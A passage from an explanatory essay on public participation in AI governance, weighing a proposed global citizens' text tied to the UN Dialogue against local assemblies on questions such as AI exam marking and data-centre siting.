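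No one is bound to answer, either. The UN Dialogue makes no rules for companies, and a docking point requires officials to listen but not to respond. Landemore accepts that no court would enforce her global text, but she argues that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to arrangements for sharing chips and computing power. That prospect would matter much less to the United States, where most of the leading developers are, than to a country that depends on others for its chips.

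These objections are much stronger against a global body that claims to make decisions than against one that informs them. A worker in Nairobi who labels data for an American company may know things about AI that no delegate in Geneva does, and she can share them without being elected to represent anyone.

Starting locally also has advantages. A city or county has a defined public and an authority that can respond to recommendations, and its residents can see whether anything changes. Local assemblies cost less, and their mistakes harm fewer people. They suit decisions such as whether a school should use AI to mark exams or where a data centre may go. They cannot settle how fast companies in other countries develop their models, because a town would have nobody to address its recommendations to.

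Linking local assemblies to the UN, as the campaign proposes, could give them somewhere to send those views. Someone would then have to reduce hundreds of local reports to a few pages for diplomats, which risks losing minority opinions, as any summary does. Places with willing funders would also hold more assemblies than others. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue could test the idea cheaply by choosing one question for the assemblies to discuss, publishing every report they received and promising a written reply.
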